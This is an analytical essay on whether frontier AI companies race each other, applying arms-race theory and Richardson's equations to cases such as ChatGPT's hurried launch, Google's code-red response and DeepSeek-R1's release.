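# Competitive reactions among frontier AI companies: do they race against each other?

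## What it means for companies to race by action and reaction

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of their time. They include OpenAI, founded in 2015, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which grew out of a British laboratory opened in 2010 and makes Gemini; and Anthropic, founded in 2021, which makes Claude. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China also train large models. Much of the field is only a few years old. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the founding of Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the French company Mistral between 2021 and 2023. The labs sell similar products and often overtake one another. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led for long, and models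 that anyone can download trail the paid ones by about four months on average.

Observers commonly call the competition among frontier AI companies a race, which implies that each lab builds, spends or releases faster because the others do. People who study arms races call this explanation action-reaction. Under the alternative, the internal-drive explanation, each lab would move at much the same pace without rivals because its founders, engineers and investors want it to. If labs mostly react to each other, restraint by one should slow the rest, but if they mostly follow their own plans, the restrained lab would lose ground and little else would change.

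*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual action-reaction account of AI safety, in which one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay the same. This mechanism is coherent, but whether it describes what the companies did has to be judged from particular decisions, and the study of nuclear weapons shows how hard that is.

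### Two explanations of an arms race

The best-known statement of action-reaction comes from a speech that Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave to newspaper editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He discussed the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a shield meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In the summary that accompanies the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that a heavy shield over the whole United States would push the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive force until it cancelled the advantage, so both sides would have spent money for no gain. He included "realistically potential actions", so a weapon that a rival might build could set off a reaction, as could one it had already built.

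The reason is how planners handle uncertainty. In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". A planner who follows that rule responds to the upper end of what the other side may be doing, and the other side's planner does the same. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had served on defence science panels, took up the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (Scientific American, April 1969). He wrote that curtailing the race would first require reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions and capabilities, and warned that recent decisions by both countries might simply make them less secure.

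McNamara's speech also contained the rival explanation, which doesn't involve an opponent. Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst, reprinted the key passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), including one about "a kind of mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works well, McNamara said, pressure builds from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence requires. Krepon also quotes a conversation from December 1962 in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to buy double the estimated requirement for strategic forces. Despite its warnings, the 1967 speech announced a limited ABM deployment, ostensibly against China. To explain why McNamara would argue against his own recommendation, Krepon refers readers to a study of bureaucratic and domestic politics in the Johnson administration.

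Later scholars made the internal account into a theory. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) cites Dieter Senghaas, who concluded from the histories of individual weapons that the action-reaction scheme was "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", and that each country's armaments policy followed its own imperatives. It also reports a longer list by Nils Petter Gleditsch, who sorted explanations into four levels: interest groups inside a country, characteristics of the country itself, its relations with others, and features of the whole system, such as technological imperatives. Action-reaction is one entry at the third level, relations with others. Each level has a plausible counterpart in AI: research teams want larger training runs, founders hold strong views about where the technology is going, rivals release models, and better chips reach everybody.

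The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the sharpest attack on the standard action-reaction theory, which held that American planners overestimated Soviet forces, built weapons to counter the exaggerated threat, and so provoked a real Soviet buildup. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the first step by comparing 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, made by Secretaries of Defense between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy. The midpoint of the predicted range exceeded the real number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and the top of the range reached it in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the midpoint averaged two thirds of the eventual figure. Over the same years, American strategic budgets fell from their 1956–1961 plateau. Wohlstetter argued that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different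 directions", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*.

Wohlstetter also objected to the theory's logic. A large threat can discourage a response as easily as it provokes one. McNamara himself had opposed a thick missile defence, arguing that the Soviets could overwhelm it. So some actions draw no response, and others follow inaction by the other side. If "reaction" covers these cases too, including decisions to cut or hold steady, the theory fits any history and becomes what he called a "portentous tautology". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a hawkish American think tank, has since repeated the objection, pointing to US moves that met no Soviet response and Soviet moves that no US action had preceded.

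He concluded more from his numbers than they support. They show that Washington did not systematically inflate the threat, but not whether Moscow was reacting to Washington. We would also expect a Soviet build-up to outrun American forecasts if Soviet leaders were determined to close an American lead. Krepon judges that the two powers always competed, though not always in lockstep, and that the action-reaction pattern was strongest in two periods: around 1970, when missile defences and missiles with several warheads matured, and about a decade later, when new intermediate-range missiles appeared. On that reading, reaction is easier to see in particular weapons than in total budgets, which is a reason to study the labs decision by decision.

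### Richardson's equations, with labs in place of countries

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, put action-reaction into mathematics. Let x be what lab A spends on developing AI in a year and y what lab B spends. For two labs with the same temperament, his model is

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = a·x − m·y + g

The left-hand side is the rate at which a lab's spending changes. The first term, a·y, is the reaction to the rival: the more B spends, the faster A raises its own budget, and a measures the strength of that reaction. The second, m·x, is what Richardson called fatigue. For a company, it covers bills, investors' limited patience, and shortages of chips, electricity and staff, all of which limit spending more as it grows. The last term, g, was the "grievance" that one country held against another regardless of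 its arms. For a company, it is ambition, the growth it would seek even without a rival.

Suppose m = 1 and g = 10 for both labs, with spending in billions of dollars a year. If neither reacts to the other (a = 0), each lab's spending settles at 10, where cost balances ambition. If a = 0.5, A's spending settles at (a·y + g)/m, or 0.5·y + 10, where y is B's spending. This rule is A's reaction function. Britain's simple reaction function before 1914 was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. If B spends 10, A moves to 15, B moves to 17.5, and A moves to 18.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 20, where both labs settle, with half of that spending due to ambition and half to reaction. In general, they settle at g/(m − a).

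If a rises to 1.2, spending never levels off, because each lab aims at 1.2 times its rival's spending plus 10, which is always more than the rival spends. If both labs start at 10, the equations give about 113 each after five years and 393 after ten.

Setting ambition to zero shows the effect of rivalry alone. With g = 0 and a = 0.5, two labs that each start at 20 fall to about 12 after a year and below 2 after five. When reaction is weaker than cost, it can double what ambitious companies spend, but it cannot sustain a race by itself. With g = 0 and a = 1.2, any spending above zero grows without limit. Even reluctant labs can race at this level of reaction. If g is −10, so that both would prefer to wind down, they do so only if each starts below 50; above 50, both keep increasing their spending. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, lecture notes on the model, quotes Richardson's comment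 on this case that much of what people blame as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness".

Labs differ in how strongly they react to rivals, and there are more than two of them. When two labs have different coefficients, the race settles as long as the product of their cost terms exceeds the product of their reaction terms. A lab with a = 1.2 and a lab with a = 0.5 therefore settle at 55 and 37.5, though either would spend only 10 alone. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when every pair is stable. The same can happen with labs. In the example with a = 0.5, if each lab responds to the sum of its rivals' spending, adding a third identical lab makes spending rise by 10 every year without settling. If each lab responds only to the leader, the two-lab result returns.

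The outcome also depends on what each lab reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which a country responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. The lecture notes show that this system is always stable. Two identical labs that behave this way end up at 10 each, the same as with no reaction, because once they are equal there is no gap to close. In this model, companies drive each other upward if they treat a rival's spending as a threat in itself, but not if they only refuse to fall behind.

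Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the four points lay very close to a straight line. Its slope implied that reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year, which would make the race unstable. Four points are few, but a bigger problem is that other processes produce the same curve. Smith stresses that exponential growth may equally come from pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from both countries responding to a third. Surveys of later attempts to estimate the equations have found only limited evidence for them. India and Pakistan looked like the best case, from 1962 until the relation broke down after 1997, about when both went nuclear. A chart of rising budgets at OpenAI,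 Google and Anthropic therefore cannot show whether the companies are reacting to each other.

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Executives do think before they act, and economists have since built models in which labs choose their pace strategically. Richardson's simpler equations remain useful because they separate reaction, cost and ambition, which relate to each other differently in a company than in a state.

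### Where companies differ from states

Unlike a government, which pays for weapons out of taxes, a lab has to raise money from customers and investors. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, filed that October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion in commitments the company has made since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, which is nearly thirteen years of sales at that pace. Anthropic must make these payments however the business performs. Such contracts weaken the fatigue term, under which spending should slow as its cost grows. A lab that has signed for ten years of computing power cannot easily cut back, and it would need new products to pay for that computing power even if it had no rivals.

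Investors can loosen the constraint for a while. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. How much investors demand in return depends on who controls the company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for long-term safety work. This argument fits Google and Meta better than privately held labs. Anthropic's founders will keep control even after it lists, because a company of its co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's charter also requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI has postponed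 its own listing until 2027.

AI companies compete for customers, unlike countries in a nuclear arms race. A missile serves its purpose by existing, whereas a model earns money only if people choose it over another. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which fits two explanations. A lab whose products age so quickly will release often for its own reasons, but the products may age quickly because competitors keep surpassing them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the objection that a lab which slows down may hand commercial leadership to a rival. That objection assumes the second explanation. Anthropic made a similar point to prospective investors, telling them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

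Competing for customers also gives labs more ways to react to a rival without speeding up development. A lab can lower its prices, and prices have moved a great deal. OpenAI cut one flagship's price by a factor of five in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. A lab can also look for a niche the rival has left alone, or publish its model for anyone to download.

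In Richardson's equations both parties last forever, but companies can fail or merge. xAI, for example, now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The possibility of failure should make some labs more reactive than others. Smith recounts a principle from biology that a rabbit is under more pressure to improve than a fox, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI, while Google also has an advertising business to fall back on. By this reasoning, Anthropic should react more strongly to Google's models than Google does to Anthropic's, unless AI begins to threaten Google's advertising.

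Rival labs also do business with each other on a scale that hostile states would hardly allow. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion for computing power under a deal that runs into 2029. Google is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller, so it earns something even when Claude beats Gemini. Richardson subtracted exports between the two alliances from their defence budgets when fitting his model, because he thought commerce offset hostility. It is less clear whether commerce softens competition between labs, because Anthropic uses the chips it rents from a competitor for models that compete with that company's own.

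### Four tests for a reaction

Spending curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the evidence has to come from individual decisions. Four questions apply to every case from ChatGPT's release in 2022 onward.

A company's decision can be a reaction to a rival's move only if the company knew of the move or expected it before deciding. That may be well before the public announcement. Labs often keep their newest systems private until release, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of two competing firms, includes a delay between development and release. But staff change employers and reporters hear rumours, and McNamara's remark about potential actions applies to executives too. The test is more decisive for some moves than for others. Training a large model takes months, so a model released three days after a rival's cannot have been trained in response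 to that release, though its release date could have been chosen in response.

The hardest and most informative question is whether the rival's move changed an existing plan. In the worked example, a lab spends 20 and would have spent 10 with no reaction, so only half of its spending is a response to competition. Evidence from before the rival's move, such as an announced release date, a budget or a staffing plan, helps because it can be compared with what followed. Wohlstetter's complaint about tautology applies here, since a company that carries on exactly as it intended is not reacting, even if a competitor did something the previous week. Changing a date also differs from changing an amount, because bringing a launch forward by a month uses work already done, while a new data centre commits money the company had not meant to spend.

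Memos, court records and the accounts of former employees can show why a company made a decision. These sources need care, because people cite rivals for many purposes. A chief executive may mention a competitor to hurry the staff, or deny having noticed one to look confident. A detailed explanation may also not match the decision, as when McNamara explained at length why missile defence would feed an arms race and then announced some missile defence. A prospectus is more credible because false statements in it carry legal penalties, although thezvi reads much of Anthropic's as repetitive boilerplate. An internal document written before the decision is better evidence than an interview given a year after it.

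Companies that speed up at the same time may be responding to a common cause rather than to each other. Two countries can arm together because both fear a third, and several labs can speed up together because they all gain access to a new generation of chips or a newly published technique. Labs that rent chips from the same few suppliers are especially likely to move together in this way. One check is whether companies with little to fear from the supposed first mover acted in the same weeks; if they did, the shared event is the likelier cause. Another is whether the response came when the rival moved or when the chips arrived. Both causes can affect one decision, for instance when new hardware makes a larger model possible in a given quarter and a competitor's launch determines the week of its release.

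## The release of ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022–2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a code red, an internal order to drop other work and meet a competitive threat. Google's response is probably the best-known case of one AI company reacting to another. ChatGPT's release seems to have been partly a reaction to another company too, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started those companies partly in response to other labs.

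### Labs founded against other labs

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies. Elon Musk had tried to stop the sale, according to the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk, Zilis and X.AI Corp., 2024), filed in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk then hosted dinners where guests discussed ways to counter Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that humanity almost definitely could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk agreed to a more detailed plan in June, and they announced OpenAI in December.

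The complaint quotes the email without the word "anyway", which appears in the fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The word matters because it shows that Altman took the arrival of AI as given and argued only about who should build it first. Someone who reasons this way can join a race without believing that he is speeding it up, but a new lab hires scarce researchers and gives the older lab a competitor. According to the complaint, Google and DeepMind offered lavish pay to keep researchers away from OpenAI, so Google was reacting to OpenAI long before either had a chatbot.

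The email is weaker evidence of Altman's own motives than it looks, because he was trying to recruit Musk and had good reason to know that Musk feared Google. Musk's messages leave less doubt about Musk's motives. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) recounts that when Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Competitors' spending therefore led OpenAI to announce ten times the planned sum. It had less effect on the amount raised, since OpenAI as a nonprofit received under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

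OpenAI (2024) published more of the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, its reply to the lawsuit. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This resembles McNamara's rule of assuming the worst plausible case. Musk concluded that OpenAI should do whatever it took to recruit the best people. In July 2017 he forwarded an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course".

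The emails about computing power make it hard to separate OpenAI's reaction to Google from its own ambition. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other big AI research group, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for about $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs. He also hoped for a new chip that would put OpenAI almost level with Google. A month earlier, he had given a reason unrelated to Google. He believed 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and researchers had recently learnt to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment. That technique would have made any ambitious lab want more chips, but Google's holdings affected how many OpenAI thought it needed to remain competitive.

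Musk and OpenAI each released selected emails to discredit the other. Both selections show the founders comparing themselves with Google, so that comparison is hard to dismiss. The trial did not settle whose account of OpenAI's early years is right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

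Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to Altman, according to a June 2026 Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. Barrington Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023) describes the pattern as a paradox in which the men who said they worried most about AI were among the most determined to build it, because they thought only they could be trusted with it. Each split created another competitor, and the companies then moved faster. Musk added another competitor when he started xAI in March 2023.

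These foundings are reactions, but their motive is closer to Richardson's "grievance" than to his reaction term. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they disagreed with how Altman ran it, not to catch up with it. Musk similarly distrusted Google. The splits also added competitors, which can matter more than how fast any one of them moves. In the earlier worked example, a third lab could be enough to destabilize the race.

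### A rumour and a two-week deadline

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and, by its own later account, withheld it from the public to do safety research. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model. Then in mid-November 2022 rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI, and Altman ordered staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as they could. Four people familiar with the matter described these events to Reuters, and one recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

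Reuters relied on unnamed sources recalling events from three and a half years earlier, and published their account while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first, a contest Anthropic won in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*). Two earlier accounts support most of it, though the same people may have talked to more than one of the three publications. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023), published about nine weeks after the launch, described an executive telling OpenAI staff in mid-November 2022 to release a free chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them because the company had spent all year working towards GPT-4. According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the column, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The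 Atlantic identified the rival as Anthropic in November 2023, reporting that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had gone round OpenAI before the order to launch.

OpenAI's staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and announced it with a blog post and one tweet from Altman. Liam Fedus, who later led OpenAI's work on refining models after their initial training, recalled that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. According to a press account that Willison quotes, others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

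The two accounts can be reconciled. "Research preview" describes what OpenAI released and how much it expected from it, while the rumour explains why it did so in November. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman hoped both to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. Some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. Low expectations also fit a defensive launch, since a modest chatbot with little publicity was enough if the purpose was to have something in public before Anthropic did.

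The rumour came before the order, so the launch could have been a reaction to competition. Competition explains the product itself less well, because OpenAI already had the models and at least two chat projects, and GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, dated from 2020. The rumour brought the launch forward by at most three or four months, an estimate that depends on a date OpenAI had only considered. It also led OpenAI to launch the chatbot with an older model rather than GPT-4, which followed in March 2023 anyway. Several companies had working chatbots in 2022 partly because they had all learnt to train large language models, systems that produce text after learning from vast amounts of writing, but this common cause cannot explain the two-week deadline.

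Altman was also reacting to a product that Anthropic had chosen to hold back, which is the kind of potential action that McNamara described. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, praised Anthropic's decision in a 2023 paper because waiting had avoided the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to spur. If Reuters's sources are right, Anthropic's waiting did not keep OpenAI from hurrying. A rumour of a working chatbot was bound to look like a coming launch, and because Anthropic's decision was private, OpenAI could not be sure how long it would last. It is unclear whether a public commitment would have reassured Altman.

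### What Google already had, and what it changed

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), before ChatGPT appeared. It had offered LaMDA to a small number of people, and the model had caused a public argument in 2022 when a Google engineer described it as sentient. Google had several reasons to go slowly. Language models state falsehoods and can produce racist or sexist text, which is more embarrassing for a company that people trust for information. A chatbot that answers a question directly may also leave the user with no reason to click on the advertisements beside the search results, and Google's search business was worth $149 billion.

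ChatGPT made it riskier for Google to keep LaMDA in limited testing. Before November 2022, doing so protected both Google's reputation and its advertising. Afterwards, users who wanted direct answers could get them elsewhere, so Google might lose the advertising whether or not it released a chatbot. This is a reaction function in the strict sense, because Google's best move depended on what OpenAI had done, even though LaMDA was no better or safer in December than in October. Google's managers seem to have seen it this way. In *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, a summary of the first New York Times report on the alarm, Li writes that the company acknowledged that users increasingly wanted direct answers.

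That report described Pichai reassigning people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI prototypes and products until a conference in May. Google also considered limiting its prototypes to 500,000 users, half the number that ChatGPT had reached in five days. These 2022 measures were fairly concrete, though "code red" was dramatic language. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reported that OpenAI used the phrase about itself three years later, when Google's models had caught up.

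A second New York Times report, which Deccan Herald carried in January 2023, drew on a slide presentation and people who knew Google's plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since leaving their daily roles in 2019. At Pichai's invitation, they met with executives several times, reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add more chatbot features to the search engine. Google planned to present more than 20 new products during 2023 and to demonstrate a version of search with a chatbot.

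The list of twenty products suggests that Google was working on many of them before ChatGPT's debut. A council of senior executives reviewed many of the plans less than two weeks after the debut, too soon for Google to have conceived and designed that many products. The list included the third version of AI Test Kitchen, an existing app for trying out prototypes, and the second version of a program that writes code. It also included an image generator, a tool for trying on clothes, a background editor for YouTube and an app that displayed shoes in three dimensions. Google had already shown some of its image generators in public. Most of these products had nothing to do with conversation, so ChatGPT is very unlikely to have inspired them. The chatbot in search is the product Google most plausibly scheduled in response to OpenAI. For the rest, the code red probably affected staffing, release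 dates and Google's willingness to release them.

Google's willingness to release products is the part of its response that bears on safety. For the search chatbot, the slides gave priority to accurate facts, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products Google set a lower standard, and would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. The New York Times also reported a "green lane" to push the staff who review the fairness and ethics of new technology to approve it sooner, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept at release. The faster review may have meant less care or only less waiting, and the slides do not give the old standards for comparison. The word "recalibrate" does suggest that managers knew they were changing a threshold in the month after ChatGPT's launch.

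Google disputed the scale of its response. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged more internal testing of its own AI products and that most employees would spend no extra time on them. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, managers wanted generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, in every major Google service with more than a billion users within months. Pichai was working on the features of individual products as a product manager would. "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall," one employee said. Some people on the AI teams had wanted to release their work for some time, and they welcomed the change because the alarm gave them permission to build products instead of only doing research. Part of what looks like a reaction to ChatGPT would therefore have happened later anyway.

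A company-wide emergency also does not necessarily mean more spending. In the same month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts after a hiring spree, which Pichai explained as a way to match people with the company's highest priorities. On this evidence, the first reaction was to move staff and attention towards AI. A Richardson-style curve of Alphabet's total budget would not show most of this shift.

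Other companies moved at about the same time, possibly for a common reason. You.com and Perplexity, two small firms, were already offering search through a chatbot in January 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing a chatbot for March, according to a Reuters report that Tony (2023) cites on a City University of New York blog. Meta and xAI released chatbots later in the year. These companies had similar technology available, and all of them could see that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, which was evidence of public demand even for companies with no search business to defend. Some of these launches may therefore have been responses to customers more than to OpenAI. Google had both reasons to act. However, its code red followed ChatGPT's release so quickly, and its executives talked so much about the threat to search, that rivalry better explains its alarm,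 even if evidence of demand would have drawn it into the market sooner or later.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a hurried preview that many of its own employees did not notice, yet it led Google, a company hundreds of times larger, to reorganise its work. Google was responding to the number of people who used the chatbot, rather than to OpenAI's budget or intentions. Nobody at OpenAI had foreseen that number, and it has no counterpart in an arms race between governments.

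### Bard and Bing

Pichai announced Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA and went first to "trusted testers", with a public release to follow "in the coming weeks". On 7 February, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft and Google announced their chatbots a day apart, so neither can have built its product in response to the other's announcement. Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, and reporters knew about its plans for Bing before Bard appeared. Google already had its LaMDA language model. Competition may have affected the timing, however. Google's reassigned teams were working towards a conference in May, and in January the company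 planned to demonstrate a search chatbot during the year. Pichai then told investors on an earnings call that Google would release its latest AI "very soon", and Google announced Bard the following week. Microsoft's approaching launch is a likely reason for the hurry. Pichai's promise to investors is another, but the two pressures are hard to separate, since ChatGPT and Microsoft were the reason investors were asking about Google.

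Microsoft's decision looks more like a planned challenge to Google than a reaction. It owned a large stake in OpenAI and had far less search advertising to lose than Google did. Documents from the Musk trial include an exchange between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Altman in which one of them describes Bing as, at some level, the "scoped ad supported version" of ChatGPT, according to Tech Emails' index. Microsoft was deciding how to sell a technology it shared with OpenAI. ChatGPT's success made the opportunity larger, but Microsoft had already been investing in OpenAI for more than three years.

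Google's haste soon led to a public mistake. In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February 2023, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

The mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard is weak evidence that competition made the company careless, because language models made such errors whether or not their makers were in a hurry. The Week's *2023* does report that Google admitted it had not thought Bard ready for the public. But Pichai said in April that no one in the field had solved the problem, in an interview described by Fordyce and Murray (2023) in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, and Google's early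 remedy was a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search. More time would not have fixed the problem in LaMDA, but it would have given someone a chance to check the sentence in the advertisement, so the rush probably did matter there. The fall in the share price is even weaker evidence, since investors that day were also judging Bing.

Google opened Bard to the public in March, the same month OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them. The phrase "pushed to deployment" fits Bard well, because Google had developed the model earlier, for its own reasons, and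 kept it from general use until waiting put the company at a disadvantage to a rival.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini

On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. This was a more serious commitment than moving up a product launch. Google had kept the two groups separate for nine years, through several changes of strategy, and merged them less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

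Google had reasons to merge Brain and DeepMind that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Sutskever's 2017 email estimating Google's computing power also included gossip about how the two groups shared it. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and that Brain's large experiments apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. He had left Google by then, and he hedged the claim. If he was right, Google was paying for two groups that competed for the same machines. That waste grows as models get larger, since a company can afford to train only a few very large ones. Rising costs would have pushed Google towards a merger eventually, but they had been rising for years without producing one, so OpenAI's success is the best explanation for the timing.

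Gemini, the first large model family from the combined lab, came out on 6 December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT. Unlike Bard, it came long enough after ChatGPT for Google to plan, train and test a new model, so OpenAI's launch could have influenced what Google built as well as when it released it. Google would certainly have trained another large model anyway, since it had been doing so for years, and a second version of its code-writing model was already on the January slides. The rivalry plausibly changed who built the next model and for what use. Researchers from two formerly separate groups worked on a single flagship, and Google put it into its public chatbot on the day it announced it, whereas LaMDA had spent more than a year with a small circle of testers. Without the company's plans from before November 2022, outsiders cannot measure how much larger or earlier Gemini was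 than the model Google would otherwise have trained.

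## How companies reacted to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, drew responses from several companies within two weeks, whereas ChatGPT had alarmed Google more than any other company. Some of the companies that responded to R1 had already announced their plans, so we can check several supposed reactions against them.

### What DeepSeek released and what it claimed

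R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach with its o1 models in September 2024 but hid most of the steps from users. DeepSeek, a start-up backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, showed users R1's steps and published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, under a licence that let anyone run or modify the model. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 in DeepSeek's own tests on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics and one of software repair.

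R1 stood out more for its price than for its scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares what developers paid per million tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek charged $0.55 for input to R1 and $2.19 for output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Other companies could also run R1 on rented chips and sell access to it, so competition would keep the price near the cost of the chips. R1 was cheap to run partly because it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or weights, at each step.

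The best-known figure for R1's cost, $5.576 million, refers to V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, leaving out earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000. In this stage, the model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. He also warns that DeepSeek reported most of its own efficiency figures and that later analyses cast doubt on them.

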